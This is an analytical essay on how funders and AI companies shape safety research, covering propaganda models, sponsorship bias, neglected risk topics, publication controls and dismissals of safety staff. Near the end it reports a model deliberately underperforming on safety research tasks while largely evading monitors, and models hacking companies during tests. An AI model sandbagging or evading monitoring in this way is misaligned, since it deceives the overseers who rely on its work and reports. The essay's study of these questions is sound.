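A company can sometimes mislead the public without funding any research, by promoting favourable findings that others have already produced. The tobacco industry funded research and also promoted other people's findings. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet that stressed favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this practice. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and read the results of some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who reads all the results, fabricates none, and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly.

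Chance supplies plenty of them. If a study has ten patients, the new treatment will fail more often than it works in about 26 per cent of such studies. With a hundred patients the figure is about 13 per cent, and with a thousand it is below 0.1 per cent. Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers' average belief as a tug of war:

*B*(next round) = *Y*(propagandist) × *Y*(scientists) × *B*(this round)

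Here *B* is the probability that policymakers give to the new treatment being better, which it is. The scientists' factor is always above 1 and the propagandist's is always below 1, so the policymakers' belief rises if the product of the two is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In many runs the scientists became more than 99 per cent sure that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was not.

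Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when the difference between the treatments was larger, and when each study had more patients. They often did worse when the field gained scientists but they still consulted the same number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from.

The propagandist can also run studies and publish only the convenient ones. With money for a thousand patients, the propagandist misleads most by treating each patient as a separate study and publishing only the failures, about 450 of them. But this costs more than sharing other people's work, and readers may discount it once they learn who paid. Weatherall and colleagues find that sharing is often more effective, especially in a large field with small studies and a hard question. The two tactics also reinforce each other, since a company that funds a research method that favors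 it will later have more convenient results to share. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reports one study from each side delays policymakers in reaching the truth, although they still reach it eventually.

The policymakers in this model never ask how the propagandist chose the studies, and they may count one study twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. In *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, Schöppl (2025) used a less simplified model with optimistic assumptions and still found industry influence a plausible threat.

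### The record in medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. It reports the difference as a risk ratio, the share of industry studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. If half of the other studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that 63.5 per cent of the industry studies do.

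| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

The third ratio is the largest, but it is based on only four papers, and its interval is wide enough to include no difference or even a difference in the opposite direction. The other two ratios are clearer. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their results less often (ratio 0.83).

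The reviewers found no difference in most of the standard signs of a badly run study, and industry studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. So something else made their results more favourable. Industrial selection would have this effect, and so would many design choices, because each study can look sound on its own. One innocent explanation is that a company may pay for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, so its trials should succeed more often. Cochrane writes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a little stronger than a comparison of existing studies can prove.

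Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Gaps can be much larger when there are few studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and found favourable results in three of the four funded by the sweetener industry, and in one of 23 without industry sponsors. With only four industry-funded reviews, the true size of the gap is very uncertain.

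The funding effect also has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, in which the studies without industry money found larger benefits. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animal studies. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

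### When the funder expects to find harm

AI safety meets the conditions for industrial selection because researchers use different methods, productive researchers attract more money and students, and a few large funders can choose among them. A company may prefer reassuring results, but many philanthropists fund the field because they fear a catastrophe. They may favour methods that find danger, in which case selection would exaggerate the risk instead of hiding it.

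Freeborn and O'Connor note that the sugar industry paid for research on fat and heart disease, while the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council paid for research on sugar and heart disease. Each side wanted evidence that the other's product was harmful.

Suppose two AI safety labs use different methods to study whether a model will deceive the people who run it. One invents a scenario in which the model has a goal and learns that its operators will soon replace it. The other reads the model's ordinary conversations. The first lab will probably find more deception. A donor who worries about future systems has a sensible reason to fund it, because ordinary conversations reveal little about how a model behaves under pressure. A company that wants to reassure its customers has an equally sensible reason to fund the second. These funding choices can shift the balance of published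 results even if neither lab cheats.

Whether that makes the literature worse depends on which method is right. In the example of the hundred labs, the harm was real, so a funder who tripled the output of the more sensitive group would raise the share of studies reporting it from 55 to 67.5 per cent, and readers would be better informed. Now suppose the harm does not exist and the two methods give false alarms 40 and 10 per cent of the time. Without the funder, 25 of the hundred studies report a harm. If the funder triples the output of the group with more false alarms, 65 of 200 do. The share rises only from 25 to 32.5 per cent, but a campaigner looking for alarming studies to publicise now has 65 to choose from.

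Readers can't tell from a study's funding which way it errs. In cardiology, doctors relied for years on a steady heartbeat as a sign that a treatment worked. This indirect measure misled them until a trial that counted deaths settled the question. Researchers studying a future catastrophe have only indirect measures, such as a model's behaviour in an invented scenario. Because they can't count the final outcome, they may keep a bad method for a long time, whether it exaggerates the danger or misses it.

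The model of selective sharing applies less well to AI research. The propagandist in the model depends on small studies that reach the wrong result by chance, but AI researchers can often repeat an automated test thousands of times at little cost, which removes most of the chance error. Repetition does not correct a badly chosen scenario, which will give the same misleading answer every time, only more precisely. Someone who wants to mislead the public about AI will therefore do better to look for convenient test designs than for lucky results.

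A tobacco company could only lose from the truth about cigarettes, whereas a donor who wants to prevent disasters should be glad to learn that one of them is unlikely, since the money could then go to something more urgent. This is a reason to expect less bias from philanthropy, though perhaps a weaker one for a programme officer or researcher who has spent ten years on that disaster. Cochrane's figures can't show whether donors bias research less, because they come from manufacturers testing their own products. The claim that donors have inflated estimates of AI risk through selection remains a prediction from the models.

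Funders with opposite preferences can offset each other's effect on the overall findings while still crowding out methods that neither prefers. If both groups in the original example triple their output, the share of studies that report the harm returns to 55 per cent. But if a third group of the same initial size uses a method that appeals to neither funder, its share of all studies falls from a third to a seventh, and most newcomers will learn their methods from the other two groups.

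## Which AI risks get studied, and what money has to do with it

AI companies publish a lot about how to train and test models and rather little about what happens when people use them. Universities do the same, but to a lesser degree. Paper counts by several teams give a fair idea of which risks researchers neglect, though it is much harder to tell whether money is the reason.

### Companies and universities compared

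*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities prominent in AI. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly about systems that produce text. A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories by title and abstract. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

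The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and testing, work that mostly happens before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16 per cent against 12.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas of risk in everyday use. About 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. The rates in this table are their counts divided by each group's total.

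| Area | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictiveness | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
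| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The overall gap comes mostly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, perhaps because a model that invents facts is hard to sell. The two groups wrote about persuasion, flattery and addictiveness at nearly the same rate. Commercial interests may discourage companies from publishing on these subjects, but they can't easily explain why universities neglected them too.

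These numbers are rough. The medical keywords listed are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about patients. An appendix gives smaller totals for both groups, and using them would narrow the overall gap to 5.3 per cent against 6.9 per cent. Strauss and colleagues used language models to check the testing category, and the models classified 15 to 35 per cent of its papers as dealing substantively with use after release. Three philanthropies, the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, funded the study, which recommends that companies give outside researchers more data.

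Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did, so the topics these companies choose get extra attention from other researchers.

### Papers that companies pay for

Companies can also fund the work of university professors. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for industry funding in the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Among the 49,811 papers from 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no named funder.

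The study's more dramatic claims are weaker. It reports that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4 and 2 per cent for the other groups. To get these percentages, Gnewuch and Ruas divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each.) The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours small groups, and the industry-funded group is by far the smallest. The study also treats a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations as if funding explained 13.3 per cent of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or 1.8 per cent.

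Its title also refers to "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than other papers cite them, but this tendency is even stronger in the other two groups. References in industry-funded papers were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 in unfunded papers.

The difference in citations remains, but it has several possible causes. Companies may pick researchers who are already well known, or fund software that its users must cite. Gnewuch and Ruas count a paper by Google's own staff as unfunded if it lists no funder. They also didn't sort papers by risk, and their data stop in 2022, so their study bears on safety research only indirectly.

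### What the older studies found

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that 10 of 17 position papers on the ethics of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, or 59 per cent, had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. It counted ties from any point in an author's career. The figure is often quoted as if it covered papers on the ethics of AI in general, and Gnewuch and Ruas repeat it as a finding about "top AI journals".

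Abdalla and Abdalla also looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish it for 149, of whom 77, or 52 per cent, had at some time received money from a large technology company. Because the funding of the other 118 is unknown, the true share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. The share was 58 per cent both among professors who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33) and among all professors who worked on AI (48 of 83), so these figures give no sign that companies singled out their potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies to the tobacco industry but do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone.

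A broader study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, published in *Science* in 2023, found that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, data and skilled people that modern AI research needs, according to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson said that academics were getting "priced out". But the six universities in the study by Strauss and colleagues still produced more than twice as many generative AI papers as the five companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that academic and industry authors write AI papers together only a third to a half as often as they would if they chose co-authors at random.

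For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied what influential papers present as valuable. They annotated over 3,500 sentences in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the papers. Only 15 explained how the work met a need in society, and one discussed possible harm. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24 to 55 per cent over the decade. Birhane and colleagues left comparing values between the periods to future work, so their figures can't show that values changed as company authorship grew. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the method to more of computer science and also leaves the link with funding to future work.

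*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty were about better ways to use human feedback in training or about how models work inside. One was about "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to test safeguards on them. None was about AI control or the risks of several AI systems interacting.

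Delaney and colleagues then asked how research on each topic would help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful. Companies benefit from research on human feedback because the technique that makes a chatbot less offensive also makes it more helpful. The researchers expected companies to remain uninterested in model organisms, interacting systems and "safety by design", which includes mathematical proofs that a system will behave. They consider the exclusion of unpublished work from their count a potentially serious limitation.

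### What philanthropists prefer

None of these studies sorts papers by philanthropic donor. Gnewuch and Ruas put foundations and governments in one group, while Strauss and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues sort papers by employer. What donors ask for and pay for is better evidence. For example, Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research supports work on AI control, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. That grant and Jaan Tallinn's interest in off-switches both reflect a leaning towards severe harms from more capable systems, although the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers the effects of AI on young people.

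Donors also affect how others describe the field. Delaney and colleagues based their categories on seven main research agendas and overviews, one of which Coefficient wrote under its earlier name. A topic that a donor had never thought of would be less likely to get its own category, and without one, people would be less likely to notice that it had no papers.

Donors can also consult experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 people from academia, industry and civil society rate 105 research areas for importance and for how much progress $10 million would buy. The researchers encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew personally, which keeps out uninformed guesses but means that the people judging an area have often built their careers on it.

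Preferences about which risks to study can spread through a community without a formal call for proposals. In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares a view of what matters and how to study it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports that they found its members share a concern with long-term and catastrophic risk, methods and overlapping sources of money, and that the community grew up mainly outside universities. They also pointed out that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. If applicants, reviewers and donors already agree on what counts as one, the donors don't need to state a preference.

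Silva found few papers on catastrophic risks after using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety, defined narrowly to exclude most work on bias and privacy, rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, training methods for alignment, or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

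The count of 28 papers understates interest in catastrophic risk. Silva's method classifies a paper that studies a model's internals as interpretability, even if its purpose is to detect when the model is lying. The community concerned with catastrophe also has roots outside universities and may publish much of its work outside the main AI conferences. Still, donors who worry about catastrophe have plainly not made it a dominant topic at those conferences.

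### Topics that few people study

Research on how AI affects its users' minds is scarce. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking skills or mental health. They found none on deskilling, the loss of abilities people hand over to machines, and only two on addiction. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. Psychologists may publish such work elsewhere, and Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues mention several recent large experiments on emotional reliance and flattery in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

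Interactions between AI systems also get little attention. Silva counted 19 papers on the topic, less than 1% of safety papers. If one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another's sales agent, the two could learn to pass hidden costs to a third party, even if each agent passes every test its own developer runs.

Safety papers also rarely use evidence from real life. In Silva's data, about 1 per cent of them studied people, 0.8 per cent used evidence from systems already in use, and 0.4 per cent involved an audit. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva, who did this work on a fellowship at the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, acknowledges that the study's definition partly guarantees this result, because it classes most research on bias as ethics. Silva therefore also checked all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, and found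 that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

A topic with few papers may still have received a lot of money. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a study of how people interact with AI would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. At those prices, $300,000 would fund one such study or at least 300 computational papers, so counting papers can make equal donations look very different in size.

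### How labels change the result

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that misinformation and factual accuracy were among the most studied risks, but Strauss and colleagues list both among the neglected ones. The two teams used different keywords, and Chalkidis and Søgaard searched whole conferences while Strauss and colleagues looked at eleven institutions.

The size of the whole field is just as uncertain. Chalkidis and Søgaard classed about 12 per cent of the 2025 papers as AI safety, roughly twice Silva's figure. But Silva classed another 6 per cent as ethics, for a total of about 12 per cent. An earlier count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and classed papers that matched both lists as mixed.

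Researchers also disagree about what makes a paper an industry paper. Suppose a paper has one author at Google and three at a university, and lists only a public agency as a funder. Birhane and colleagues would count it among papers with a corporate author. Strauss and colleagues would credit Google with a quarter of it. Gnewuch and Ruas would count it as a paper that industry did not fund. Bengio and colleagues mark a reference as industry-affiliated only if a company published it or employs more than half of its authors, so they would leave this one unmarked.

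### Whether money is the cause

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts existential risk first. Their counts are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

Companies may study what only they can study, which would explain their work on alignment, since few universities can train a very large model. But companies also have the records of how people use their products, so they should lead research on everyday use, and judging by their publications, they lag behind. This is the best evidence for a commercial motive in any of the counts, because a published finding that a chatbot is addictive could help someone who sues its maker. The counts cover only published work, though, and a company may study addiction and keep the results to itself. Delaney and colleagues also mention more innocent reasons for not publishing, such as the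 danger of teaching attackers how to beat a safeguard, or the effort of writing a paper.

Researchers also choose employers that suit their interests, which can shift what a company publishes without anyone changing topic. Suppose one new PhD graduate loves taking models apart and joins Anthropic, while another wants to know why a hospital's software misjudges some patients and stays at the university. Anthropic's papers will then lean further towards interpretability. The company influenced this outcome by choosing whom to hire, much as the drug companies did when they selected cardiologists. But a rule protecting its staff from interference would not change which risks get studied in this case, whereas funding the hospital study would.

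The time and money a study takes can produce the same pattern even when funders have no preference. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as the biggest obstacles to doing research with people. Some also had supervisors who discouraged such work. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most. Still, if funders like both topics equally, one that needs patients or schoolchildren will attract fewer papers than one that needs only a computer.

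Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why researchers overlook deskilling and addiction. Laws require companies to deal with other harms first, and companies have little commercial reason to discourage use. An insult in a chatbot's answer is easier to see than a slow loss of skill. Academics under pressure to publish prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and they tend to follow industry's lead. These reasons sound plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list relies heavily on their own perception.

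### How to separate influence from self-selection

A grant competition offers a fairly good test. Suppose a foundation scores 200 applications and funds the best 50. The applicants ranked 45th and 55th are probably much alike, and luck may have decided which of them got the money. A research team could compare those just above the line with those just below it over several years, and have people who don't know who won sort all their papers by topic. The effect of the grant would be:

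Influence = (winners after − winners before) − (near-misses after − near-misses before)

For example, harms in everyday use might be the subject of 30 per cent of both groups' papers before the competition, and five years later of 15 per cent of the winners' papers and 25 per cent of the near-misses'. The winners' share would have fallen by 15 points and the near-misses' by 5, so the grant would account for the 10-point difference. If both shares had fallen by the same amount, the grant would have had no visible effect on what people study.

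Applicants may change their plans to suit the foundation before it scores their applications. Both groups will then already have shifted, and the comparison could miss the change. The team should therefore start its "before" period well ahead of the announcement and also follow similar researchers who never applied.

A study of how funding affects research topics must also count the people who leave the field. Suppose that 100 researchers apply to a foundation for grants. Half study how models work internally, and half study how models affect users. The foundation funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Everyone with a grant stays in the field, and half of the others quit. That leaves 45 people who study models' internal workings and 30 who study effects on users, so the first group has grown from 50 to 60 per cent of the field although nobody has changed topic. A study that checked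 only whether the remaining researchers had changed topic would wrongly conclude that the funding had no effect.

The effect of jobs on what researchers study is harder to test than the effect of grants, because no company hires by a score that outsiders can see. A study could compare, over time, the topics of researchers who join a company with those of researchers who decline an offer. If the recruits' topics began to shift a year or two before the move, self-selection would be the more likely explanation, but if they shifted only afterwards, the employer probably influenced the change. This evidence would be weaker than the evidence on grants, because people who decline an offer may differ from those who accept in ways that also affect what they study.

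Foundations would have to release the scores of applicants they rejected, which they may not want to do. The collapse of FTX allows a test that doesn't need the foundations' cooperation, because researchers lost their Future Fund grants for reasons unrelated to their topics. If those researchers later moved towards the interests of the remaining funders, and similar researchers with secure grants did not, that would be evidence that funding influences what researchers study. The sample would be small, but a team could start with public lists of grants and papers.

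## How companies control the research of their own staff

Researchers at a frontier company have access that outsiders lack, but they need someone's approval at almost every step from idea to publication.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that its newest model hides its mistakes during long programming jobs. She must first persuade her manager that this matters more than the work already on her list. Then she asks for enough computing power to run 5,000 jobs, but she gets enough for only 200 because the same chips could serve customers or train the next model. If the model hides a mistake in one job out of a hundred, she would find about 50 cases in 5,000 jobs. In 200 jobs she would find two on average, with about a 13 per cent chance of finding none.

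A researcher at an AI company finds a fault in one of its models and writes a paper about it. Lawyers check the draft for trade secrets and for sentences that could help someone sue the company. Communications staff consider how journalists might report it. A security engineer asks her to cut a passage that would teach attackers how to trigger the fault, which may be good advice. A senior manager then decides whether and when the paper can be published. If the manager refuses, she can accept the decision or resign. Even if she resigns, her contract will forbid her to reveal confidential information, and much of her wealth may be in company shares that she can't yet sell.

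Even if nobody tells a researcher to change a result, she may choose a less contentious topic for her next proposal because she has learned what the company will approve.

Staff may also show personal writing to their employer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He says that he showed the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, and that he speaks only for himself. Nothing suggests that anyone asked him for changes.

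### Computing power and team closures

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to the promised share. By the time of that report, OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

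The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the amount set aside would not grow with OpenAI's total computing power. If a company with 100 units of computing power sets aside 20 for safety and its total doubles every year, those 20 units will be 1.25 per cent of its 1,600 units after four years. OpenAI never explained how it would count the share, so a breach would have been hard to prove even with full access to the accounts.

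A company can also redirect research by reorganising. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI moved computing power and staff time from longer-term research to ChatGPT, and that several senior researchers left as a result. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety.

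Journalists read this denial differently. Engadget apologised for the first version of *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and reported that the only change was that the team's head had left that post. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added the denial but still said the work had been spread across existing teams. Whether these people can still choose their projects and delay a release matters more for the research, and the denial doesn't settle that.

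### Permission to publish

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors submitted a conference paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her.

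Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was submitted with one day for review instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google colleague, answered that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal, Google applied a stricter test to a paper that criticised its products. The paper came out in 2021 and became widely known, so Google did not keep its argument from the public. But later in December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in another paper.

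Google DeepMind's rules have since become tighter, according to current and former researchers who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025. They described more layers of review and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. They also said that the company had held back a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers on security weaknesses and publishes them routinely. The delay seems to have been meant mainly to keep ideas from competitors. It can still weaken safety research, because a company may have replaced a model by the time a paper about its faults appears.

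At OpenAI, the economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025 after telling colleagues that his team was drifting from rigorous analysis towards advocacy for the company. Sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, OpenAI's spokesman Rob Friedlander denied this and said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Both could be right, since a larger team can publish more papers and still leave out the unwelcome ones. Only OpenAI could test this fairly, by comparing what the team found with what it published.

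Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He left partly because so many people had come to review the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. His account is useful because he did not oppose review in principle. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and considered some limits reasonable.

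### Contracts and equity

A non-disparagement agreement, unlike a non-disclosure agreement, forbids even criticism based only on public facts. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

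Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, which embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

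A threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out, so Altman's first assurance addressed only part of the complaint. The episode also gives outsiders a reason to read the public record from before 2024 carefully, because former employees who said nothing critical may have been content or may have signed non-disparagement agreements.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side of each case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them.

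| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Mikita Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details |
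| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager in safety | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

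Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, particularly those that reveal gaps in its monitoring. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for sharing it. That reading is possible, but it depends on the researchers' account of what OpenAI told them.

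The effect on other staff depends less on who is right, because employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules can protect themselves only by having fewer of them. The three therefore asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside groups. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending METR's access. That has not happened so far. In November, METR was among the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

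OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document that he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comments. He had also warned the board about weak security, but OpenAI said those warnings had not led to his dismissal.

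### Why companies' bad news is hard to interpret

Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model quietly did worse work when a task was described as safety research. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16 per cent when they were described as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company published the findings even though they cast doubt on both the model and the monitoring.

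*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) gives other examples. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. These admissions support the view of Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that outsiders still can't fully trust companies' accounts of their models' safety.

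Readers can learn little from a company's published bad news about how much remains unpublished. If one company makes 12 embarrassing findings in a year, another makes 200, and each publishes ten, readers see ten honest papers from both. To compare the companies, they would need the total number of findings at each, which only the companies know. Readers also cannot assume that the published findings are typical, because a company may prefer to disclose faults that it has already fixed or that someone else was about to reveal.

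Leaks and outside investigations can show that a company withheld information, but not how often this happens. Koch notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced a breach, and that it did not disclose at least one other incident for weeks, until external investigators found it. Altman said of these delays that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Time spent investigating may explain some of the delay, but OpenAI disclosed both incidents only after outsiders had discovered them.

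### What whistleblower laws protect

California has the most specific law for AI staff, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to stop them from doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

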